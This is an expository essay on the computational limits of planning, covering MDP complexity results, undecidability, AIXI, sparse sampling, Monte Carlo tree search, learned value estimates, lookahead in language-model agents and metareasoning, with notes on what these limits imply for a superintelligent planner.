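Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied planners that always see the exact state. They considered a finite horizon, an infinite horizon with discounting, and an infinite horizon where the planner minimises its average cost. They proved that all three problems, already known to be in P, are also P-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem in P. Highly parallel computers therefore most likely can't solve them very much faster, and this would apply to a superintelligence that runs on a million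 machines at once. If every action has a certain outcome, however, the problems can be solved very fast in parallel.

A polynomial-time guarantee is of limited use here, because the running time is measured against the size of the input, which is a full table of states and transitions. For the company with 100 plots, that table has more rows than anyone could write down, even though a page of rules might describe the process. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, showed that for some very succinct descriptions, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. This limit is proven, whereas many hardness results depend on the unproven conjecture that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the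 Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, concluded that Markov decision problems can be solved efficiently in theory, but that large ones still lacked fast practical algorithms.

Planning is even harder if the planner can't see the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version, run for a finite number of steps, is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This fits the earlier point that exploring one path at a time saves memory but not time. Nobody has proved that such problems need exponential time, though most complexity theorists expect they do.

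A planner could make the problem easier by considering only policies with short descriptions, but it would still be hard. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, even calculating the expected reward of one given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Finding the best small policy is complete for a harder class, roughly the problems that can be solved by guessing a policy and checking it with a PP calculation.

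#### Problems that no algorithm solves

With an unlimited horizon, even unlimited computing time can be insufficient. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that it is undecidable whether a planning problem has a plan whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every problem. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, explain that the result applies when the horizon is infinite or has no fixed end and the planner has only probabilistic information about the state.

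A planner could go through all plans in order of length and compute each one's probability of success. It would eventually find a good enough plan if one exists. Otherwise, it would search forever, and there is no general method for determining that it should stop.

Ordinary choices can depend on the same kind of threshold question. Suppose the planner can either lease its land for 50 or enter a long venture that it can only partly observe. To choose correctly, it needs to know whether any policy for the venture is worth more than 50.

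Even a small problem can be undecidable. The computer scientist Günter Rote constructed a case where the question is undecidable even though the actions and transition probabilities are fixed and only the starting probabilities vary. In a variant where each state has its own numerical value, six states are enough to make the question undecidable.

Madani and colleagues report that their results also apply to approximation. Over an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can always distinguish a problem where some plan succeeds at least 99% of the time from one where every plan succeeds at most 1% of the time.

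Madani and colleagues prove that the exact threshold question is also undecidable with discounted rewards, but discounting lets a planner get as close as it likes to the best value by ignoring rewards after some finite number of steps. With bounded rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 1,000 makes up at most 0.0043% of the largest possible total. The planner can ignore it unless the best value is extremely close to the threshold. But it has to plan a thousand steps ahead, so the approximation can be computable and still require far more computation than Lloyd's limit allows.

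#### The probabilities themselves

All of this assumes that the planner already has its probabilities, but working them out can be hard too. A belief network is a diagram of uncertain facts in which the probability of each fact depends directly only on the facts with arrows leading to it. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given fact in an arbitrary network of yes-or-no facts has any chance of being true. A fast algorithm for this would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

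This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose coin tosses decide whether each basic statement is true, other facts record whether each of the puzzle's conditions holds, and a final fact is true if they all hold and false otherwise. The final fact has a positive probability exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So to find out whether some future is possible at all, a planner may have to work out whether a very hard puzzle has a solution.

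Kinney (2022), in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, also describes Paul Dagum and Michael Luby's results on approximation. Random simulation can efficiently estimate how likely a fact is before the planner has observed anything, but no comparably efficient method works for every network once the planner has to take observations into account. Dagum and Luby later found an efficient method that works if every combination of facts has a nonzero probability. Precise estimates still take many simulations, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin of error. If an estimate takes one minute, one with a margin 500 times smaller takes about 174 days.

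### AIXI

The planners in these theorems know how their world works, or at least the probabilities that govern it. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has to learn this as well. At each step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. If it looks ahead to step $m$, it chooses the action

$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(\gamma_tr_t+\dots+\gamma_mr_m\big)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

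The alternating maxima and sums perform backward induction over every possible future percept. The $\gamma$s are the discount weights, and $\xi$ is AIXI's mixture of computable environments. Infinite-horizon AIXI takes the limit as $m$ goes to infinity.

AIXI would be an excellent learner. It builds on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that uses the same kind of mixture. If the data come from a computable source and a predictor given that source would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E+O(\sqrt E)$ errors. So AIXI would not need an unreasonable amount of data. It can't be built because its mixture includes programs that run forever without producing their next percept, and no algorithm can identify all of them, since doing so would solve Turing's halting problem.

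Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how uncomputable it is. A quantity is computable if an algorithm produces it, to any precision requested, and stops. It is limit computable if an algorithm can keep revising its answer and eventually get arbitrarily close, without ever being able to announce that it has done so. Anything harder requires an oracle for the halting problem, a device that no ordinary computer can imitate. Their results for an infinite horizon with discounting are:

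| Planner | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| One that knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with Hutter's original definition of value | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| AIXI with a step-by-step definition of value | Not computable; the bounds leave open whether it is limit computable | Limit computable, but not computable |

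The negative results for AIXI hold for a particular choice of the universal computer that sets its weights. Leike and Hutter trace them to two causes. The first is that the planner may never be able to establish that two actions are equally good, even though either would do. Accepting any action within a small margin of the best removes this difficulty. The second is that Hutter's original definition counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts, and a planner can't check that the percepts will continue forever. The step-by-step definition avoids this problem by counting rewards as they arrive, as the Bellman recursion does.

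The planner in the first row can get within any margin of the optimum by an ordinary computation, though it may take a very long time. So AIXI is uncomputable mainly because it considers every possible environment, rather than because it plans far ahead. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be at least limit computable, since otherwise it couldn't guide practical research. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes another agent that meets this standard. It explores deliberately, and in the long run its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero.

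Limit computability is a weak standard, however, because no computable rule can determine how long to wait for a good answer. The results also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without a bound like this, AIXI's expected utility may not exist.

### What this implies for a superintelligence

A superintelligence might be able to plan across many futures even though it couldn't examine every one. As a physical system, it could not work through 10¹²⁰ paths one at a time, and no amount of intelligence makes an undecidable problem decidable. But the theorems about the difficulty of planning concern exact answers, or guaranteed approximations, for every problem of a given form. If P differs from NP, any fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem must fail on some inputs, though those inputs may be rare, or nobody may ever need to solve them.

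The number of samples a planner needs can depend heavily on its method. Planners that sample a tree of futures may need a number that grows exponentially with the horizon, and in the worst case they do if they have only a black-box simulator. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) describes a planner that instead draws one shared set of possible next states at each step. It rates every candidate action against this set, giving more weight to the states that the action is more likely to produce.

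They prove that the computation required then grows only polynomially with the horizon, under three conditions. The shared sample must overlap well with the states that each action leads to, values must not jump sharply between similar states or actions, and the sampled actions must include one close to the best. These conditions are plausible for many physical control problems, and the method did well in simulations of them. They are less plausible when one action, such as selling the land, leads to states that the other actions never reach.

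Kinney defends a version of the pessimistic inference, though about people rather than machines. He applies it to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority. If people should make sacrifices to guard against any catastrophe that is possible and bad enough, they need to know which catastrophes are possible. Cooper's theorem suggests that no efficient method can determine this for every theory of the world. Kinney therefore thinks that longtermism may fail to guide action if P differs from NP.

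Commenters objected that any model a forecaster uses to get a probability must be tractable. They argued that the important question is how well these models predict, and that Cooper's theorem has no bearing on that. Another commenter thought the argument proves too much, because it would also undermine confidence in short-term projects.

Kinney replies that people reason well in systems they understand, and suggests that a tennis player returning a serve may be close to optimal. He doubts that this extends to events that have never happened and for which nobody has a well-tested model. He also sees no reason to expect the most harmful events to be in the parts of a network where inference is easy.

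The objection about tractable models seems right to me as far as the theorem goes, and it applies equally to a superintelligence.

A superintelligence would also have to use tractable models, and its plans would be only as good as those models. By definition it only has to plan better than people, who are subject to the same theorems and have much less computing power. Kinney's doubt about unprecedented events still applies in a narrower form, because a planner can quickly compute a probability from a simple model with no guarantee that the result is consistent with its other beliefs.

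Hard cases also arise in practice. Cryptographers deliberately create problems that are hard in nearly every instance. A plan that depends on guessing a 256-bit key would have to search about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, and nobody knows a feasible shortcut for a well-designed cipher. An opponent who knows how a planner approximates can also look for situations where the approximation is poor. But the planner only needs a good plan, and there may be one that avoids the hard problem, such as asking someone who has the key to share it.

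## How sampling and learned estimates replace most of the tree

When there are too many futures to examine, a planner can examine a random sample of them. Kearns and colleagues developed an algorithm that does this, called sparse sampling, and proved how well it performs. The algorithm needs only a simulator. The planner runs it in the current state, takes the action it returns, and then runs it again from the new state.

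With $k$ actions, a width $C$ and a depth $H$, one run goes like this:

1. For each action, call the simulator $C$ times and keep the $C$ next states.
2. Do the same from every state just drawn, and repeat until the tree is $H$ steps deep.
3. Give every state at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Work back to the start. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of its $C$ sampled states, and a state is worth as much as its best action.

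In symbols, this is the Bellman recursion with a sample average in place of the sum over all states:

$$\hat V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\hat V_{h-1}(s_i)\Big],\qquad \hat V_0(s)=0$$

With two actions and $C=3$, every state has six successors, so there are 36 states two steps down and 216 three steps down. In general, the bottom row has $(kC)^H$ states. The number of states in the world doesn't appear in this formula, for the same reason that a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. If an action has a billion possible results, a sample of a hundred is far too small to show which are likely, but the planner only needs their average value, and the error in an average depends on the size of the sample and the spread of the values. The company with 100 plots could therefore use sparse sampling even though nobody could write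 down its table of states. The tree still grows exponentially with the horizon, because each extra step multiplies the number of states in the bottom row by $kC$.

### What the guarantee is worth

Kearns and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the algorithm's expected value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from every state if the planner uses these settings:

$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4},\quad V_{\max}=\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},\quad H=\Big\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{\lambda}{V_{\max}}\Big\rceil,\quad C=\frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\Big(2H\ln\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}+\ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\Big)$$

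Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. Take an easy case, with two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 1. The largest possible total is $V_{\max}=10$, so the planner may lose up to a tenth of it. The settings come out as follows:

- $\lambda=0.0025$.
- $H=79$, the first depth at which $10\times0.9^H$ falls below 0.0025.
- $C\approx1.6\times10^7\times3{,}427\approx5.5\times10^{10}$.
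- The bound on the running time is $(2C)^{79}\approx10^{872}$, up to a constant factor.

Lloyd's limit for the whole universe is about 10¹²⁰ operations, so nobody will ever run the algorithm with these settings. The settings also don't reduce the work in most problems, because the sampled tree is smaller than the complete one only if an action can have more than 55 billion outcomes. If each action had ten possible outcomes, the complete tree of the same depth would have 20⁷⁹, or about 10¹⁰³, paths.

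The proof shows why the number is so large. Values at the bottom of the tree are set to zero, so they may be wrong by as much as 10. Each step back towards the start multiplies that error by 0.9 and adds a little sampling error, and after 79 steps the error is at most 0.025. The chosen action is then at most 0.05 worse than the best one. Losing 0.05 at every future step, discounted at 0.9, adds up to at most 0.5. The other 0.5 of the tolerance covers the rare runs in which some sample is misleading. To keep those runs rare, the proof requires every estimate in the tree to be accurate at once, which takes an enormous $C$.

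A working planner doesn't need the theorem's guarantee, because many errors sit in branches that don't affect the decision, and others cancel. 10⁸⁷² operations are enough for the guarantee, but a typical problem may need far fewer. The same algorithm may do well with a depth of 5 and a width of 20, although the guarantee no longer applies.

Some exponential growth in computation is unavoidable, however. Kearns and colleagues consider a tree with two actions at every node and a reward at one randomly chosen ending. Nothing along the way hints at where the reward is, so a planner with only a simulator has to try a large share of the endings. Their lower bound is trivial at a tolerance of 1, but at a tolerance of 0.01 and the same discount it is about 10¹³ simulator calls. Every action in this example is deterministic, so the difficulty comes from the lack of clues and not from chance.

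They also suggest ways to reduce the computation. Later steps count for less, so the planner can draw fewer samples there. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, which is still 10⁴³⁶ in the example. Merging identical states at the same depth helps more when the planner can reach only a few states, because no level of the tree then has more nodes than there are reachable states. The planner can also use estimates of value instead of zeros at the bottom of the tree, and these estimates have turned out to matter most in practice.

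### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling puts as much computation into an obviously bad action as into a promising one. Monte Carlo tree search grows a decision tree through repeated simulated runs and sends more of them down the promising branches. Each run starts at the current state and follows the existing tree, with the planner using a selection rule to choose an action at each node. When the run leaves the tree, the planner adds a new node at that point. It estimates the new node's value, traditionally by playing random actions to the end, and then updates the average value of every node the run passed through.

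Everything depends on the selection rule. If it always picked the action with the best average so far, one unlucky run could condemn a good action for ever. UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", is the classic rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. In the form that Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, analyse, it picks the action $i$ with the highest score

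$$B_i=\bar X_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the average result of the runs through action $i$, $n_i$ is the number of those runs, and $p$ is the number of runs through the node as a whole. The square root is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried.

Suppose a node has had 100 runs. Action A has had 80 of them and averages 0.6, and action B has had 20 and averages 0.5. Adding each action's bonus gives A a score of 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94 and B a score of 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next run goes to B. B's bonus shrinks as it gets more runs, so if B keeps doing worse, the runs return to A. In the long run UCT tries every action infinitely often, and its average result approaches the best possible.

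UCT can take a very long time to find the best plan. Coquelin and Munos describe a chain of decisions in which the planner can leave or continue at every step. With ten steps, leaving at once gives a reward of 0.9, leaving after one step gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the last step. A planner that never leaves gets 1. Each step along the best path therefore looks worse than the one before, until the end. Most of UCT's early runs leave at once and get 0.9, while the few that continue get less.

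The bonus fails to correct this because it is calculated as if all the results from a node came from one fixed distribution, when in fact the distribution shifts as the planner keeps changing its choices further down the tree. The average for "go on" mixes many poor early runs with the good ones that might follow, so the score isn't a real upper limit on how good the action could be.

The original proof of how long this takes contained an oversight, which Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, correct. For a chain of 16 steps, their formula implies that UCT needs at least e³², or about 8 × 10¹³, runs before it first finds the reward of 1. A complete binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 endings, so plain exhaustive search would be over a billion times faster. They extend the argument to the selection rule in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo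 and its successors. With 20 steps and typical settings, that rule needs at least 2²⁵⁶ runs, about 10⁷⁷, for a tree with about a million endings. (The worked examples in the paper give even larger numbers than its formulas do. These figures come from the formulas.)

The result assumes that ties go to the wrong action and, for AlphaGo's rule, that all moves start with equal prior probabilities. It also assumes that the search keeps revisiting parts of the tree where it can learn nothing new. If the result of every action is certain, a planner could avoid this by marking an ending as finished and never returning to it.

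Coquelin and Munos also offer a safer rule, with a bonus large enough to give a true upper limit. It avoids UCT's failure on the chain, but it must explore almost evenly for a time that grows exponentially with depth. If one half of the tree contained only zeros and the other only ones, UCT would quickly favor the half with ones, while the safer rule would take much longer. UCT is fast because it relies on early results to be informative, and on the chain they are misleading.

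### Learned values and learned priors

Random play is a crude way to estimate the value of a position. A learned value estimate comes instead from a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and predicts the final result. Better estimates allow a shallower search. An error of $e$ at the bottom of a search $h$ steps deep contributes an error of at most $\gamma^he$ at the start. In the example with a discount of 0.9 and totals up to 10, a planner that assigns zero to every state at the bottom must look 44 steps ahead to bring this error below 0.1. If its value estimates are always within 0.2 of the true value, seven steps are enough. With two actions per step and no chance events, that is 128 endings instead of about 18 trillion.

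A move prior cuts the width. It is a second learned function, which takes a state and gives each action a probability of being worth examining. In AlphaGo's successors the selection rule, as Orseau and Munos give it, picks the action with the highest

$$Q_i+c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{p}}{n_i+1}$$

where $Q_i$ is the average value found so far, $P_i$ is the prior, and $c$ is a constant such as 2. After 100 runs through a node, an untried move with a prior of 0.3 has a bonus of 6 and gets a run almost at once. One with a prior of 0.01 has a bonus of 0.2 and may wait for several hundred more. The rule never rules a move out completely, but a good move that the prior dismisses can stay unexamined for as long as the search lasts.

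DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses both functions. During training, search finds better moves than the prior alone would suggest, and the network learns to predict those moves and the results of the games. The next search then starts from a better network.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated, examined 70 million. AlphaZero examined 40,000 a second in shogi and 16,000 in Go. These speeds show how much the network narrowed the search, but they don't compare total computation, because each of AlphaZero's evaluations requires a large neural network. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a search of every move would use up 80,000 positions just after the third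 move ahead. If the prior narrowed each position to three candidate moves, the same number of positions would be enough to search ten moves ahead.

AlphaZero was given the rules, so it could compute exactly which position followed each move. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn its world model too. It searches over internal summaries of the position, which don't have to reproduce the board as long as it can predict rewards, values and good moves from them. Learning the model extends the method to problems where nobody can write down the rules, but errors in the model add to errors in the value estimates.

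### Coarser actions and simpler states

People rarely plan one movement at a time. An oil company that compares drilling a test well with leasing treats drilling as a single action, though it consists of thousands of smaller ones. Researchers call a routine like this an option. It has a condition for starting, a policy to follow, and a rule for stopping.

Planning in longer steps shrinks the tree because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The sixty-day problem with ten actions and ten outcomes a day had 10¹²⁰ paths. If the planner instead chooses among ten routines that each last ten days, and sorts the results of each into ten kinds, it makes six decisions and the tree has 10¹² paths. But it can no longer consider plans that its routines can't express, and the best of those may be much better than any plan it still considers.

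How much value the planner loses depends on whether its routines can react to what they find. If the only drilling routines in the oil problem were "drill, then continue" and "drill, then stop", the planner would lease the land, like the one that had to commit in advance, even though it calculated the expected value of each routine correctly. It needs a routine that drills and then decides whether to continue based on the rock.

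The planner can also merge states. The company with 100 plots, each untested, good or bad, had about 5 × 10⁴⁷ states. If the plots are interchangeable, it only has to know how many are in each condition, which leaves 5,151 states. Merging loses nothing if, for every action, the merged states have the same reward and the same probability of leading to each of the other groups. If 20 of the plots lie by a river and are worth more, the planner can count them separately, which gives 767,151 states, still few enough to handle easily.

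The difficulty is knowing which differences matter. Neighbouring plots often share their geology, so an untested plot beside a good one is a better prospect than one beside a bad one. A planner that keeps only counts can't represent this relationship, and searching over the counts for longer won't reveal it.

If actions are continuous, such as the thrust of an engine, a planner can't list them all. A common technique, which Lev-Yehudi and Indelman describe, limits a node to $kN^\alpha$ actions after $N$ visits, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the limit is 10 actions after 100 visits and 100 after 10,000. This lets the planner examine a few actions in some depth before it adds more.

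### What makes real problems easier

All these methods can fail badly in the worst case, but some of them play superhuman chess. Presumably the problems people care about have some structure that the hidden reward and the chain of decisions lack. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tried to measure that structure in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They collected 155 problems from common benchmarks (67 Atari games, 55 levels of other video games and 33 grid puzzles) and worked out the full table of states for each. Some had tens of millions of states or more.

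Researchers found that in about two-thirds of the problems they studied, a planner can act optimally by a simple method. For each action, it works out the average result if all later actions were random, then takes the action with the highest average. Random play is terrible, but in these problems its average results still ranked the best action first. The method was optimal in 80 of the 95 problems that PPO, a popular learning algorithm, solved within five million steps. PPO solved only 15 of the 51 problems where the method was not optimal.

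The effective horizon generalises this. Suppose the planner tries every sequence of $k$ actions, finishes each with $m$ random runs, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. With $A$ actions, define

$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min_k\big(k+\log_A m_k\big)$$

where $m_k$ is the number of random runs needed for at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If no number is enough for some $k$, that $k$ doesn't count. Learning an optimal policy for a problem of $T$ steps then takes about $T^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ steps of experience, compared with about $TA^T/2$ in the worst case.

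The effective horizon is about as long as the problem when only one sequence of actions earns a reward, as in the hidden-reward tree. It is short when every correct action earns something, even if all those rewards arrive only at the end, because random runs reach the end and still show which early actions helped. Delay alone therefore doesn't make planning hard. The chain on which UCT fails has a long effective horizon because going on and then acting randomly always looks worse than leaving.

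For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2. With three actions available at each step, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of experience, and the effective horizon gives about 2 × 10⁸. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the problems PPO solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.81 for the effective horizon and 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

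This is good evidence about games, but games are unusual problems because designers build them so that people can learn them, which usually means giving regular feedback. Every problem in the collection is also deterministic, with a short list of actions and at most 200 steps. Calculating the effective horizon requires the full table of states, so a planner can't use it to tell in advance whether a new problem is easy. The measure also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar ones.

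#### Sharing futures among branches

Graph Sparse Sampling, the 2026 method of Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, relies on overlap between the states that different actions can reach. This overlap lets it value all the actions at a time step using one shared layer of sampled states. For each action, the planner averages over these states, weighting each state by the probability that the action leads there, divided by the probability with which the planner drew it.

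Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of sampled states needed for a given accuracy over $T$ steps then grows as $T^5$, and the number of weighted terms as $T^9$. Doubling the horizon multiplies the sampled states by 32 and the weighted terms by 512. In ordinary sparse sampling with a fixed width, doubling the horizon squares the size of the tree.

This result doesn't contradict the lower bound of Kearns and colleagues, as the hidden-reward tree shows. The new bound depends on the largest ratio between an action's probability of reaching a state and the planner's probability of drawing that state. In the hidden-reward tree, each action leads to one node with certainty, while a uniform draw over the bottom row picks that node with probability $1/2^H$. The ratio is therefore $2^H$, which makes the new bound exponential too. The $T^5$ result also assumes that the planner can calculate transition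 probabilities, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide.

In one test the planner steered an object with four position and four velocity coordinates, using 64 candidate actions per state and 512 shared states per step. It took at most 0.7 seconds per decision and did at least as well as two tree-based planners that had up to one second. Results were more mixed in a simulated moon landing. The tree planners were strongest when time was short, but their average results fell with more time, while the shared-layer planner stayed stable. Its weakness is that someone has to choose where to draw the shared states and actions. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman guided these choices with simple controllers written for each task, and they acknowledge that poor choices can waste most of the computation.

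### Lookahead in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually writes out some reasoning, takes one step, and repeats. Several 2026 studies examine whether explicit search improves its choices, and their results seem to conflict.

The most favourable results come from *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its agents answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a database, where a step that looks relevant can lead to a dead end. The paper compares four methods: choosing the best-looking next step, keeping several partial paths that look best so far (beam search), trying out a few short continuations (lookahead), and its own method, FLARE, which runs Monte Carlo tree search three steps deep, takes one step, and plans again. The accuracies are averages over four language models and two agent designs on three sets of questions. The last column shows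 how often the agents' first step was a trap, a step with a high immediate score and a poor eventual result.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | First step is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% |

Beam search improved accuracy but fell into more traps, because it keeps more paths without looking any further along them. Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad, and that one step of lookahead fixes this in some problems. Any fixed depth of lookahead can still fail in the same way, because the decisive reward may lie one step beyond it.

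FLARE relies on the shortcuts described above. A language model proposes a short list of actions, which serves as a move prior, and the planner reuses its score for a path when it meets a similar one. In one test, the full method got 74.9% right using 21,000 tokens. Without the short list, it needed 61,000 tokens to match that accuracy. Without the reuse of scores, accuracy was almost unchanged but token use rose to 34,000.

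These were favourable conditions for search. Each step had only one possible result, and the database extract for each question was guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. The models, versions of Llama and GPT-4o, were well behind the best models of 2026.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board and used another model to turn their written reasoning into search trees. The 14 models whose full reasoning the researchers could read looked between 1.00 and 3.48 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for human players in earlier research. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for the number of candidate moves.

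Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's moves from its tree. For every model they fitted, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted better than one that used the whole tree. When only one formula was right, it was the first 1,236 times and the second 512 times. Deleting parts of the reasoning also suggested that the shallow parts mattered most. So the models mostly chose their moves without using the deeper continuations they had written down.

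The comparison with people is rough, because the researchers measured depth from the language models' written reasoning but estimated it for people by fitting a model to their moves. A language model may also calculate things it doesn't write down. The study left proprietary systems out of this analysis because they show only summaries of their reasoning.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether a good world model would help agents by letting them try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, pushing boxes and moving objects with a robot arm. Most models did worse on average with this simulator than without it, and only the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some models hardly ever used it, and the larger GPT models used it less than the smaller ones.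 Qian and colleagues attribute most of the failures to how agents decide when to simulate, interpret the result and act on it.

These findings are compatible because the language models had different tasks. In FLARE, a conventional program decides which futures to simulate, averages the results and picks the best action, while the language model only proposes and scores. The agents of Qian and colleagues had to do all of this themselves. A planner still has to compare the futures a simulator produces, and the models in these studies did this poorly without help.

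An outside search program takes a lot of computation, though. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a planner that proposes $K$ actions, predicts one step ahead for each, and picks the best, which takes $K+2$ model calls per step. With five candidates, that is seven times as many calls as an agent that just reasons and acts. Looking two steps ahead with five candidates each time would require 30 predictions instead of five. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) describes an agent that varies how far ahead it imagines according to its goal and progress, and reports higher success rates.

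Training can also replace some of the search. Wang and colleagues report that an agent without search succeeded on 61.3% of a set of simulated household tasks, and the same agent with FLARE succeeded on 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without explicit search. Much like AlphaZero's prior, it had already learned during training many of the choices that a search would otherwise have to find.

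## How a planner decides when to stop searching

A planner that searches only part of its tree has to decide when to stop. More simulated runs might turn up a better plan, but they take time that the planner could use to carry out the best plan it has found. The standard answer is to treat each computation as one more action and weigh its expected benefit against the time it takes. This is called metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the approach to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who proposed it independently in 1968.

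### The value of a computation

Suppose a planner rates its two best moves at 10 and 9. More search would either raise the second rating to 15, with probability 0.25, or lower it to 7, with probability 0.75. If the rating falls, the planner still plays the first move, so the search gains it nothing. If the rating rises, it switches to the second move and gains 5. The expected gain from searching is therefore 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, minus whatever the planner loses by delaying. If each minute of delay lowers the value of either move by 0.5, the search is worth doing if it takes one minute but not if it takes three.

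The two possible new ratings average 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 7 = 9, which is the current rating. They must average to the current rating because a planner that expected the search to raise it on average should raise it before searching.

Now suppose the search could move the second rating only to 8.5 or 9.5. The first move stays ahead either way, so the search has no value, even though it would make the rating more accurate. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, lists both reasons to skip a computation: the time it takes outweighs the gain, or its result can't change the decision.

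Searching the leading move can also pay. If more search would move the 10 to either 12 or 8 with equal probability, the planner switches to the 9 in the bad case and is better off by 1, so the search is worth 0.5. The good case adds nothing, because the planner would have played that move anyway. In general, the value of a computation $c$ is

$$VOC(c)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_a m_a(\text{after }c)\Big]-\max_a m_a(\text{now})-\text{cost}(c)$$

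where $m_a$ is the planner's rating of action $a$, and the expectation runs over the possible results of the computation.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that a planner can rank computations arbitrarily badly if it ranks them by how much information they yield. Suppose the planner thinks two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but knows that their values differ by only 0.01. Finding out which is better yields a full bit of information but raises the expected value of the planner's choice by only 0.005. Checking a 1% chance that a neglected plan beats both by 100 yields only about 0.08 bits but raises the expected value by 1. However, if there is a limit to how bad a choice can be, a computation that yields very little information about what matters to the choice can't be worth much.

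### Why simulations are not slot machines

UCT, the selection rule from the previous section, comes from the theory of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants the highest total winnings, so every pull of a bad machine loses money. Hay and colleagues point out that simulated runs differ because simulating a terrible move takes the same processor time as simulating a good one, and only the move the planner finally plays has consequences.

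A bandit rule therefore rechecks poor-looking moves too rarely, even though discovering that one is better than it looked may be the only result that could change the choice. It also doesn't say when to stop, because it was designed for an endless series of pulls.

Hay and colleagues found that choosing simulations also differs from the classic bandit problem with independent machines and discounted winnings. In that problem, the gambler can score each machine from its own record alone, and always playing the highest-scoring machine is optimal. No such score exists for simulations. In their example, plan A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and plan B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The planner can find out either value exactly, but each check reduces its total payoff by 0.2. It also has a third plan with a known value.

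If the third plan is worth −2, the planner should check A first. Its expected value is then 1.05 after subtracting the resources used for checking, compared with 1.01 if it starts with B. If the third plan is worth 1, the planner should check B first, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 if it starts with A. The best order changes even though A and B stay the same, because the value of the safe third plan affects which result is more likely to alter the decision.

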